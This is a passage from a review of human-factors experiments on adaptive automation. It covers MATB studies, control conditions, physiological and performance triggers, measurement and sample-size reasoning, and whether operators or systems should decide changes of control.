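Raja Parasuraman and three colleagues then tested whether people would catch more of the automation's errors if they first spent some time doing the automated task themselves. They describe the experiment in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy studies.

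Eighteen people who were not pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while the automation did the system monitoring. The researchers had programmed the automation to miss some engine malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Because the researchers injected these failures themselves, they knew exactly when a participant should have responded.

The experiment had three groups and lasted 90 minutes, split into three sessions of three ten-minute blocks. The static group had automated monitoring throughout. The second group took over the monitoring in block 5 and gave it back in block 6, after a warning. In the third group, people took over in block 5 only if they had been catching fewer than 57% of the malfunctions.

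Participants need training first, and the amount is a compromise. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used a slide deck and a ten-minute practice trial for its version of the MATB. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* describes a process-control experiment with seven participants. Each trained for more than ten hours, and only people whose performance had become steady went on to the main sessions. Brief training lets an experimenter test more people, but they are still learning when the measurements begin.

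The main measure in the Navy experiment was the percentage of malfunctions missed by the automation that the participants caught. The three groups did not differ significantly over blocks 1 to 4, when they all had the same automation, and each caught about 35%. After block 5, the two groups with a manual block caught about 62%, compared with roughly 30% for the static group in block 6. This advantage shrank over time.

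This is good evidence that a period of manual work helps, but it does not show that the automation has to adapt to the person. The second group switched to manual work on a fixed schedule and benefited about as much as the third. Average detection was 35%, so most people in the third group probably fell below the 57% criterion, and the two groups may have had nearly the same treatment.

### Manual, static and yoked conditions

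An adaptive system differs from unaided work in several ways at once. It provides automation, it changes the division of work during the task, and it times those changes to suit the person or the situation. Each needs its own comparison:

| Comparison | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Static automation against manual work | Whether automation helps at all |
| Adaptive against static automation | Whether changing the division of work helps |
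| Adaptive against yoked automation | Whether the timing of the changes matters |

In a yoked condition, the experimenter records when the automation switched on and off for one participant and replays that schedule for another. Both participants get the same number of switches and the same amount of help, but the timing doesn't depend on the second participant's state.

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, had a particular reason to use one. Their system switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control according to the participant's brain activity. Earlier experiments had shown that switching often on a fixed timetable could improve performance. In one of them, six pilots tracked best when control changed every 15 seconds. The brain-based system might therefore have helped only by switching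 often, which a timetable could do without brain measurements.

Prinzel and colleagues assigned 36 people to an adaptive group, a yoked group or a group with a random sequence of changes. The adaptive group tracked more accurately and reported less workload than either of the others, so frequent switching alone cannot explain the results. Fairclough, Venables and Tattersall also included a yoked condition in *The Use of Autonomic Measures for Biocybernetic Adaptation*, where they used bodily signals such as heart activity and breathing to control the MATB's automation.

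Yoking replays one person's automation schedule to another, so it may take help away just when the second person is overloaded. An adaptive system can then outperform the yoked one partly because the yoked timing is harmful. A static condition guards against mistaking that harm for a benefit of adaptation. If adaptive automation outperforms yoked automation but only equals static automation, a designer has little reason to build the more complicated adaptive system.

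In a study in the Navy collection, Brian Hilburn and three colleagues used the same technique to compare control by the person with control by the computer. They let some participants decide when to automate the tracking task, then had the computer impose the same pattern on others. People who choose a change know it is coming, so the researchers put a warning on the screen before each computer-controlled change. Otherwise, surprise could have explained any difference between the groups.

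Many experiments lack these comparisons. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cite a study by Wilson and Russell in which people controlled four simulated drones and looked for targets. When physiological signals suggested that an operator was overloaded, the computer slowed the targets down and made messages about the drones easier to reach. Performance was 50% better than without the aid. But the experiment had no static condition, and slower targets would probably help anyone at any time, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the aid itself and how much from its timing.

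They make the same objection to a driving-simulator experiment in which Itoh and Inagaki compared having no support with having warnings, soft protection or hard protection. All three kinds of support were adaptive, so the success of hard protection shows that support helped but doesn't show that making it adaptive helped.

Even a study with a static condition can mislead if the conditions differ in something besides adaptation. In another driving experiment in the review, the adaptive system sounded alerts when a driver drifted out of position, while the non-adaptive one only displayed the car's position in the lane. Drivers kept to their lane better with the adaptive system, but this may be because an audible alert attracts attention in a way that a display does not.

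The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion about workload. O'Hara and Higgins expect adaptive automation to look less demanding than manual work but more demanding than static automation, because people have to keep up with the changes. But several experiments in their review found lower workload with adaptive automation than with static automation, so the second expectation is doubtful.

Order matters too when each person tries every condition. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), participants flew six simulated missions, listed in the order unaided, conventional autopilot, AI recommendations, then the same three again. Average performance was 64% unaided, 81% with autopilot and 89% with AI recommendations. If everyone flew in that order, the AI mission came last in each set of three, and practice alone could produce the same ranking. The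 usual remedy is to give different people different orders. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) randomly assigned 72 students to six task orders, with 12 students in each.

### What to measure

The most obvious measure is task performance. In the MATB, this includes the distance between the circle and its target, the time taken to respond to a light, and how far the fuel tanks stray from the right level. But O'Hara and Higgins note that such results do not show how people achieved them. A crew may keep a plant running while confused and close to overload, and may be unable to handle the next problem.

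The main measures for supervisors concern failures. The detection rate is the share of failures the person notices, and the detection time is how long that takes. Return-to-manual time runs from the failure, or from the machine's request to hand back control, until the person is controlling the task acceptably. Timing only the first touch of the controls would make a hasty but wrong response look good.

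Experimenters can also measure how well people work after they take a task back from automation. Hilburn and colleagues compared ten minutes of manual work before a period of automation with ten minutes after it. Performance was 3.75% better afterwards, so they found no decline. But people had always had more practice by the second manual block, which could have hidden a small loss.

Supervisors can err by leaving a failure uncorrected or by interrupting automation that is working properly. Counting only missed failures favors supervisors who intervene constantly. In a hypothetical test with 10 failures and 90 periods of normal operation, Anna intervenes in 9 of the failures and 45 of the normal periods, while Ben intervenes in 8 failures and 2 normal periods. Anna misses one fewer failure, but Ben is much better at telling failures from normal operation.

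Signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from their general readiness to act, expresses this ability as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The hit rate is the share of failures that lead to an intervention, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal periods that do. Anna's d′ is about 1.3 and Ben's is about 2.9. Anna may still be the better supervisor for a dangerous process, since she misses one failure fewer than Ben at the price of 43 more interruptions. That is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than 43 times as much harm as a needless interruption. An experiment should therefore report both kinds of error, along with interventions that were prompt but wrong.

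Situation awareness is harder to observe. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, point out that having to freeze the task limits the method's use in real settings. The task also has to give participants something to interpret and predict. For *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, the researchers modified the MATB so that the state of one simulated system could cause the autopilot to disengage, which let them ask more about meaning and prediction. A supervisor can know that a tank is emptying without knowing that the automation has stopped filling it, but O'Hara and Higgins complain that many studies do not say whether their questions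 concerned the system, the automation or both.

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They normally do this after a session or during a pause, so their ratings reflect an overall impression that can hide a brief peak in workload.

A secondary task gives a more continuous estimate. The experimenter adds a minor job, such as watching a gauge, and tells participants to do it only when the main task allows. If they keep up the main task but neglect the gauge, they presumably have little capacity to spare. The inference fails if their performance on the main task also drops, because they may have decided to pay more attention to the gauge.

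### Why the first failure is different

Only the first automation failure in an experiment can surprise participants, because until then they have seen the automation work every time. Afterwards they know that it can fail, what a failure looks like and which response worked, and they may watch more closely for the rest of the session. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) uses the term "first automation failure effect" for the impact of that failure on a user's performance.

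An average over many failures therefore measures something different from the response to a single unexpected failure. Participants in the Navy experiment knew that the automation would miss things and that catching what it missed was part of the job. Their 35% detection rate is informative about systems that fail fairly often, but less so about a system that works for a year and then fails once, because its supervisor may never have seen a failure.

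An experiment on how people respond to the automation's first failure cannot include that failure in the training or hint at it in the instructions, and the automation must work long enough for people to get used to it. Each person then provides only one useful observation, perhaps after an hour of work. The failure may still not be a complete surprise, since people who volunteer for an experiment on automation may suspect that something will go wrong.

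### How many people a test needs

Suppose that a designer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that supervisors fail in fewer than 1% of the cases in which they need to intervene. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the probability of seeing n successful interventions in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. The designer needs a run so long that this probability is no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

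The test therefore requires 299 interventions without a failure. If one person fails, the number rises to 473, and if two fail, to 628. When the claim concerns first failures, each intervention must come from a different person.

The same calculation shows how little a perfect score means in an experiment of ordinary size. If everyone succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as this:

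| People surprised once, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A good system can also fail the test. If supervisors fail in 0.5% of cases, half the rate the designer allows, the chance that 299 people in a row succeed is only about 22%. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, about a quarter of such tests would include at least one failure.

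Surprising 30 people ten times each costs less than surprising 300 people once, but it provides less information. Participants would be surprised only the first time, and observations from the same person tend to resemble one another. Statisticians approximate the equivalent number of independent observations by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten observations per person and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented but moderate value), 300 interventions provide about as much information as 107 independent ones.

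Comparing two designs takes far fewer people than proving that failures are rare. If 30% of people catch a first failure with one design and 60% with another, a study with about 42 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small laboratory studies can therefore help researchers choose between designs, but they cannot establish that the better design is safe. For very low failure rates, an experiment with people can supply only part of the evidence.

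### A testbed from 2024

A testbed is a simulation that researchers can adjust for different experiments. The version of the MATB that Vogl and colleagues built for the US Army can automate any of the four tasks, and the researcher sets how reliably the automation performs each one, on a scale from 0 to 100. This reliability can steadily rise or fall during a session. The original NASA program could automate only two tasks, and its successor only one.

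Researchers can also vary whether the participant or the computer switches the automation on and off. Participants can do it themselves, or a flashing light can prompt them when their performance falls below a threshold. In a forced handover, the computer takes over a task at a set time or when performance drops too far, and the participant cannot take it back until the time is up or performance has recovered. Vogl and colleagues present the performance-based forced handover as new to the MATB.

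The program records each participant's performance and the state of the automation about 20 times a second, and can synchronize these records with signals from the body. It can also collect workload ratings from 1 to 10 at chosen intervals without stopping the simulation. Because it records when automation was on and allows handovers at set times, a researcher could give one participant's schedule to another, as a yoked condition requires.

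"Reliability" has a peculiar meaning in this program, however. In system monitoring, the automation responds correctly to every light, and lower reliability only makes it slower. Its response time is

time limit × (1 − reliability/100)

With a limit of 10 seconds and a reliability of 75, the simulated automation takes 2.5 seconds to respond every time. Real automation with a reliability of 75% might respond instantly to three lights out of four and ignore the fourth. A supervisor can learn to expect a regular delay, but has to keep watching for an occasional omission. To study a surprise failure, a researcher would have to keep reliability high for a long time and then suddenly drop it to zero.

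### Students, short sessions and simulated stakes

According to O'Hara and Higgins, most of the experiments they reviewed used students with very little training, on much simplified desktop versions of real systems. Researchers still recruit students. For example, the 72 participants in the facial-movement study were undergraduates who received course credit.

Experiments with students can still reveal real weaknesses, but the size of an effect may not carry over to experts. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that both novices and experts become complacent about automation and that simple practice does not cure it. In the Navy collection, people who were not pilots caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand and about 32% when they supervised automation, a fall of roughly 43 points.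 Experienced pilots fell by roughly 15 points, from about 70% to about 55%. The comparison included only eight pilots and twelve novices, so neither figure is precise, but a designer who used the novices' figure to make calculations about airline crews could still be badly wrong.

Short sessions are less of a problem for effects that appear quickly. In the Navy experiments, monitoring had deteriorated after about 20 minutes of automation. But an afternoon in a laboratory cannot show what happens after months of uneventful supervision, when manual skills may have faded and trust is based on thousands of successes. To get enough data, experimenters also make automation fail much more often than any organization would tolerate in real use, which probably keeps participants more alert than real supervisors.

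Experimenters can only partly make up for the lack of real danger in a simulator. In the 2025 study of situation awareness, participants lost money for every second that part of the simulated aircraft was outside its normal state. A fine motivates people, but it does not reproduce fear or responsibility for passengers. The missing pressure could bias the results either way. Participants may watch less carefully because a missed failure has no serious consequences. They may also step in more readily than they would at work, where stopping a process needlessly can cost a lot of money and require an explanation to the boss.

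## Laboratory experiments on what should trigger a change of control

An adaptive system must measure something to decide when to change the division of work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, list five options: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a computer model of the operator, and combinations of these. O'Hara and Higgins leave models off their list because a model only helps to interpret other measurements. Many experiments also use task load, the amount of work coming in, such as the number of aircraft to control. Task load is a property of the situation, unlike workload, which also depends on the person.

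### Critical events and task load

A critical event is the simplest trigger because the system only has to recognize that something has happened. De Greef and Arciszewski propose such triggers for a warship's command centre in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, where the threshold is usually a distance. The computer steps in if the crew has not identified an approaching contact by the time it reaches a set range, or has not engaged a hostile missile. They regard this as a safety net for when the crew misses something, and use other triggers to relieve a crew that has too much to do.

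Event triggers require designers to foresee the relevant events, and they do not account for how the operator is coping. They can also withdraw automation. O'Hara and Higgins describe a control system for General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor that can run normal operations automatically but returns to manual when the reactor shuts down suddenly or a turbine trips. This may be sensible if the automation cannot handle abnormal conditions, but it gives operators more work when they are likely to be busiest.

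With a task-load trigger, the system measures the amount of work and helps when it passes a threshold. In 1997, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a computer aid that suggested descent paths for aircraft. The aid was either always on or came on only when traffic exceeded a set density. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that the controllers' pupils and heart rhythms indicated lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. Because the comparison was with static automation, the result supports adaptation itself.

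Later experiments with students supervising simulated military vehicles gave mixed results. O'Hara and Higgins summarize three of them, all of which included static automation:

- Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) based the amount of help on the number of targets on the screen. When the load rose, students' detection of threats suffered less with adaptive than with static automation, but it held up just as well with no automation. When the load fell, adaptive automation gave the best threat detection. Workload did not differ significantly.
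- Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that more automation helped whether the load was high or low, and that the switching in adaptive automation hurt performance when the load was high.
- De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) provided help only when students had many vehicles to supervise. Target detection was no better than with static automation or manual work, but workload, situation awareness and trust improved.

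The 2011 result on switching is a problem for the whole approach. A task-load trigger adds help when the load is high, so the benefit of that help has to outweigh the disruption of switching to it.

A count is also only a rough guide to workload, because a beginner may need help with the same number of contacts that an experienced officer can handle alone. De Greef and Arciszewski had 18 students monitor 9, 19 or 34 radar contacts, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and their ratings rose significantly with each step. But the steps were large, and the experiment did not use the count to switch any automation.

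### Task performance

With a performance trigger, the system scores each operator's work as it happens and adds automation when the score falls below a threshold.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested one trigger for a change of control with 16 young adults. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot on five-minute simulated missions. They identified targets that the drone found, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered radio messages and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed that a map symbol had moved. The last task measured situation awareness.

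Halfway through an adaptive mission, after four symbols had moved, the computer checked how many moves the person had noticed. If the score was below 50%, a program took over target identification for the rest of the mission. In the static condition, the program took over at the same moment for everyone. The table gives the scores for the second half of the missions and the workload ratings for whole missions.

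| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive automation did significantly better than static automation on map changes and workload, but not on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that basing help on each person's performance has a benefit of its own.

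This is hard to accept because in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions (four per person), including all the high-load ones, the person scored below the threshold and got the program. In those missions it arrived at the same moment and did the same job as in the static condition. The timing of the help therefore cannot explain most of the difference, and chance or some unnoticed difference between the conditions seems at least as likely an explanation. The Navy experiment with a 57% criterion had a similar weakness.

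Four observations are also a very small sample for judging anyone. Someone who notices 60% of changes on average will notice at most one of four about 18% of the time, and will then get help they do not need. Someone who notices only 30% will notice at least two of four about 35% of the time, and will then get no help. Counting over more changes would reduce these errors but delay the help.

In a 2011 experiment by Gloria Calhoun and colleagues, as O'Hara and Higgins describe it, participants supervised several simulated drones, and the computer combined their results on tasks such as image analysis into one performance score. The computer increased the automation when the score was low and reduced it when the score was high. Participants did better at image analysis and rated their workload lower than they did with static automation. Other tasks showed similar trends, but not all the differences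 were significant. In a 2012 follow-up, people worked faster and more accurately with adaptive automation than with static automation, but differences in rated workload, situation awareness and trust were not significant.

These experiments are better evidence for performance triggers than the 2009 experiment, because the automation changed with the person's score. Designers still have to decide what goes into the score. Miller, Miller and Calhoun (2014) compared a score that counted all tasks equally with one that gave more weight to important and frequent tasks. Neither performance nor workload differed significantly, but participants preferred the weighted score and found its changes less disruptive.

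Performance triggers are inherently unstable. If the help works, the score rises above the threshold, the system withdraws the help, and the score may fall again. They are also slow. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo say that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to respond, which may make them impractical in real missions. In a highly automated system, the supervisor may also do so little that there is no performance to score.

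### Which part of the task to help

When the main task provides no score, performance on a secondary task can indicate how busy an operator is. David Kaber and colleagues (2005) had students clear simulated aircraft for landing while watching a gauge. The automation turned on when students did poorly on the gauge task and off when they did well. de Greef and Arciszewski consider such an extra task unfeasible outside the laboratory, where it would give a busy operator more work.

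Kaber's experiment is more useful for what it found about which kinds of help work better. The researchers automated one of four stages of the work at a time, from information acquisition to action implementation. According to O'Hara and Higgins, adaptive automation helped more when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. The experiment compared kinds of adaptive help with each other, so it does not show that adaptive help is better than constant help.

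The result might depend on what made this task difficult, rather than reflect a general rule about the stages. A 2013 experiment by Grant Taylor and colleagues supports this explanation. Sixty students operated a simulated ground vehicle while they looked for threats on a video feed and for changes on a map. The demands were mainly visual. Half the students heard a sound whenever the map changed, and the others got automatic driving, which reduced their manual work. Students with the sound correctly identified 55% of the map changes, compared with 42% for those with automatic driving.

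The experiment favours adaptive help over static help less strongly than O'Hara and Higgins suggest. They cite it as evidence that adaptive help works, and outperforms static help, when it matches the demands of the task. Students with the sound identified about 60% of map changes when it was always on and 50% when it switched on and off with the load. Both groups were somewhat better at spotting threats with adaptive help. Heart measurements suggested that adapting the help reduced workload for the group with the sound but increased it for the group with automatic driving.

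The design partly explains the loss on map changes. The researchers delayed the automation's response by three minutes after each change in load, to imitate the time a system would need to detect the change. High load lasted up to six minutes, so students went without the adaptive help for half of the time they needed it.

Kaber and Mica Endsley (2003) used no trigger and changed the level of automation on a fixed schedule. Students eliminated moving targets while monitoring a second display, and the researchers compared several levels of automation with manual and fully automatic operation. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the level of automation mostly determined situation awareness and performance on the main task. Low levels gave the best performance, and intermediate levels gave better awareness. The schedule of changes mainly affected workload and performance on the second task. Scheduled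 changes are not strictly adaptive, but the study shows that a badly chosen level of automation can matter more than the timing of changes.

### Estimating workload from the brain, heart and eyes

Physiological triggers don't require an extra task or any visible action by the operator. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A heart recording gives the time between beats, which usually varies less as workload rises, and electrodes near the eyes pick up blinks and eye movements. These signals measure workload only indirectly, so researchers use a classifier, a program that learns from examples which patterns go with easy and hard work.

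Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built one for air traffic control. It worked as follows:

1. Each person controlled simulated traffic for three minutes with an easy load and three minutes with a hard one, while nine electrodes recorded brain activity.
2. The program removed the effects of blinks, cut the recording into overlapping two-second pieces and discarded pieces that movement or speech had spoiled.
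3. For each piece, it measured the strength of slow theta waves at the front of the head, which tend to grow with difficulty, and of somewhat faster alpha waves further back, which tend to shrink.
4. It chose the measurements that best separated easy from hard work and gave each one a weight.

During the experiment itself, the program computed a score for every new piece of the recording:

y(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + b

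Here the f terms are the measured strengths of the waves, the w terms are their weights, and b is a constant. The program then averaged the score over 30 seconds. If the average exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for that person, the system switched on its help. It showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio, made collision warnings more conspicuous and hid aircraft that did not concern the controller.

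Twelve student controllers worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with this system and one without it. It helped more often in the hard part than in the easy part. With the system, the EEG score was lower in the hard part, and the controllers reacted faster over the whole scenario. Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly.

The experiment compared EEG-triggered help with no help, so it does not show that the brain measurements were necessary. Highlighting the right aircraft might be just as useful if it were always on. The evidence for reduced workload comes from the same EEG score that controlled the help. The classifier learned to separate sparse traffic from dense traffic, and the help removed aircraft from the screen, so some of the fall in the score might reflect a less crowded display. The faster reactions are more convincing because they are independent of the EEG.

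On the practice data, the classifier was right about 75% of the time. Suppose a trigger correctly identifies 75% of both overloaded and normal moments, and the operator is overloaded a tenth of the time. In 1,000 readings, it would detect 75 of the 100 overloaded moments but would also react to 225 of the 900 normal ones, so three out of four reactions would be mistaken. Averaging over 30 seconds should reduce these errors, but it also slows the system down. If the score jumps from below the threshold to an equal distance above it, the average takes 15 seconds to cross.

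Wilson and Russell's 2007 drone experiment combined brain, heart and eye signals, but it too compared adaptive help only with unaided work. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that high readings do not necessarily mean poor performance, since people may be coping by working harder. The body also reacts with a delay.

### Less automation for an inattentive supervisor

An operator with too little to do may instead need more work. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used EEG to estimate air traffic controllers' vigilance and gave them more to do when it was low. Fourteen professional controllers supervised two 45-minute scenarios in a highly automated simulation of the airspace around Munich. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the system checked every five minutes whether the controller's vigilance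 had been mostly low. If so, controllers had to resolve conflicts themselves, and the display highlighted aircraft they had not looked at recently.

With the adaptive system, the classifier rated controllers as having low vigilance 39% of the time, compared with 60% under constant high automation. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner. Their ratings of workload and mind wandering did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure performance, because the fully automatic mode required no actions from the controllers.

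The comparison with static automation makes this study stronger than the 2016 study in one respect. But anyone who gets some manual work may stay more alert than someone who gets none, whether or not a brain measurement decides the timing. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a condition with randomly timed changes. They trained the classifier using the first five minutes of a 15-minute session as the example of high vigilance and the last five as the example of low vigilance. The classifier could therefore also have learned to recognize anything else that drifts during a session, including the electrodes' contact with the skin.

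The Munich experiment reduced automation when attention flagged, but a designer could instead increase it. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, tested both responses, using the direction of the driver's gaze as the trigger. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times during each drive. In the "backup" condition, they normally steered by hand, and the automation took over when they looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. In the "forced" condition, the automation normally steered, and it handed the steering back to them when they looked away for 1.5 seconds. Each system returned to its normal state after the driver had looked at the road for 4.5 seconds in total.

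| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

The forced condition had the best average because the automation steered for 76% of the drive. But its largest error was 3.14 metres, which put the middle of the car outside the 5-metre-wide lane. Designers who looked only at the average would choose the system that returned control at a dangerous moment. Car makers already do something similar when they switch off driver assistance because the driver is inattentive, though usually after warnings.

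Twenty-two of the 31 drivers preferred the backup. They also looked away from the road more when they had it, so the trigger changed the behaviour it was measuring. When the eye tracker lost sight of a driver's eyes, the system treated the driver as distracted. It also failed to react to some distracted drivers, because they glanced back and forth so quickly that they never looked away for a full 1.5 seconds. The study compared two uses of a trigger but had no condition in which the automation always steered, so it cannot show that either use is better than constant automation. Constant automation would presumably have produced the smallest errors, because the simulated automation never failed.

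### Combining triggers

A second measurement can resolve some of the ambiguity in the first. In de Greef and Arciszewski's system, the ship's computer assesses every radar contact in parallel with the crew. A growing number of disagreements between the two, together with slow responses to alerts about them, suggests that the crew is falling behind. The computer also estimates task load from the number of contacts and how many are hostile, suspicious or unknown. In an experiment, eight naval personnel performed better with an adaptive system that relied mainly on the performance measures than with a non-adaptive one, and reported no difference in workload or trust.

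Combined triggers also did better in two experiments with students that O'Hara and Higgins review. Li and colleagues (2013) had students move a simulated robot arm. Performance and workload were generally better when either the student's command or a drop in performance could change the automation than in the other conditions, which included static automation. Ting and colleagues (2010) used heart and brain signals together to trigger changes in the automation of a simulated cabin air system. People performed better with this system than with one that responded to errors. O'Hara and Higgins call the error-based system non-adaptive, but the experiment looks more like a comparison of two triggers. Such comparisons are rare in this literature, because most studies test one trigger against no trigger and so do not show which trigger is best.

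### Thresholds and rapid switching

Any measurement that hovers around its threshold can make the automation switch on and off every few seconds. O'Hara and Higgins consider the danger greatest with physiological measures, which can rise and fall quickly. Wilson and Russell warned that such rapid changes might interfere with the operator's work.

Even a single switch can disrupt performance. In a 2007 experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues, students played Tetris, sometimes with an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Turning the aid on or off mid-game disrupted their mental rotation of the blocks. The switches followed a schedule, so they may have come at bad moments, but switches triggered by noise would be no better timed.

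In the experiment with six pilots, tracking was better when control changed every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60, which seems to contradict this. But those changes came at regular intervals, so the pilots could prepare for them. Tracking also requires little memory of the previous minute, and the automation may have corrected accumulated errors before handing the task back. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter suggest a similar explanation for why their drivers steered better by hand in the backup condition: the automation returned the car to them in the middle of the lane. Frequent switching may therefore suit a task of continuous correction and still be harmful when the operator has to work out the situation again after each change.

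Designers can limit switching by averaging the measurement over a longer period, using separate thresholds for turning help on and off, or keeping each setting for a minimum time. Taylor and colleagues proposed a slight delay before each change so that the system can check that the new state will last and avoid disturbing the operator for a "fleeting level of demand".

A delay filters out real overload as well as noise. Suppose a system switches only after three high readings in a row, and the readings are independent. If each reading has a 25% chance of being high by mistake, the chance of three mistakes in a row is 1.6%. But if an overloaded operator produces a high reading 75% of the time, the chance of three in a row is 42%, so the system will often need more readings before it helps. How long it can safely wait depends on how fast things can go wrong. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 29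 metres in the 1.5 seconds that the gaze trigger needed, and it would cover almost 600 metres in the 30 seconds over which the air traffic system averaged its EEG score.

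## Laboratory experiments on who should decide the change

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether the operator or the system should have invocation authority, the power to decide when the automation changes. A system that averages a brain signal over 30 seconds may react later than an operator who notices the strain and presses a button, but an overwhelmed operator may never press it. Researchers have tested the alternatives mostly on students in simple simulations.

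### Three positions

Charles Billings and David Woods, two leading advocates of human-centred automation, argued that authority must stay with the person. In Inagaki's summary, only the operator may decide how and when the division of work changes. This is stricter than a right of veto because it rules out even a helpful takeover started by the machine. Rouse and Inagaki accept the principle for most situations, but make exceptions for operators too busy to ask for help and for emergencies, such as an engine failure just below V1, in which a moment's hesitation does more harm than a machine's mistake.

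Others want both the operator and the machine to be able to start a change. O'Hara and Higgins see an advantage in this because an operator who understands the situation may still run out of time, do nothing or do the wrong thing. They also warn that although a change started by the machine takes no effort from the operator, it can be disorienting and temporarily worsen performance.

Designers in the nuclear industry have mostly let operators choose the level of automation. Électricité de France, for instance, built a prototype control system in which operators chose how far to automate each procedure. O'Hara and Higgins found no published test of it, so the evidence has to come from laboratories.

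### Experiments that favour the operator

Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) gave people several tasks at once, including tracking and resource management. In one condition people did everything by hand, in another the computer always did the tracking, and in a third they could decide when to automate the tracking. According to Inagaki, they managed resources most efficiently when they could decide. The computer never started a change, so the experiment supports flexible over fixed automation but doesn't test whether people choose better moments than an automatic trigger would.

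Shaw and colleagues (2010) had students use three simulated drones to find and attack targets. The students tracked targets best when they could choose among three levels of automation, less well when they could choose between two, and worst with manual control alone. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the extra automation could explain this result, regardless of who controlled it. The students handled an unexpected event about equally well in all three conditions.

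Hilburn and colleagues came closer to a fair test in their Navy study, which replayed one person's pattern of automation to another. Inagaki reports a slight disadvantage when the computer started the changes. But the computer was using someone else's timing, and a trigger that responded to the person at the controls might have done better.

In an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), students supervised several simulated vehicles with low, medium or high automation. In some trials the students set the level themselves, and in others the computer raised it when their performance fell and lowered it when they improved. O'Hara and Higgins report that people performed better and felt more confident when they set the level, but had a higher workload.

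The laboratory's own account, *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), is less favourable. People who set the level of automation were slightly better at detecting changes but took slightly longer to analyse images, the task whose automation they were controlling. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating work keeps operators alert to unexpected events, while managing the level takes up some of their time.

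### Experiments that do not

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues ran two experiments for *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Each had 40 students, and they analysed the data from 36 of them. The students did the tracking, monitoring and fuel-management tasks of the MATB. In the first experiment, an EEG measure of engagement switched the tracking task between manual and automatic control. In the second, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted the computer to do the tracking for 10 seconds. Each experiment also had a yoked group.

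| Who decided when to automate tracking | Fuel-management error | Workload rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The EEG system | 159.8 | 58.6 |
| Nobody (yoked to the EEG group) | 146.3 | 63.3 |
| The student | 182.8 | 73.5 |
| Nobody (yoked to the students who decided) | 127.7 | 60.5 |

Students who controlled the automation managed fuel significantly worse than their yoked partners and reported significantly more workload. Both groups had the same automation at the same times, so the difference probably comes from having to decide. Bailey and colleagues explain that these students had the extra task of watching their own performance and judging when they needed help.

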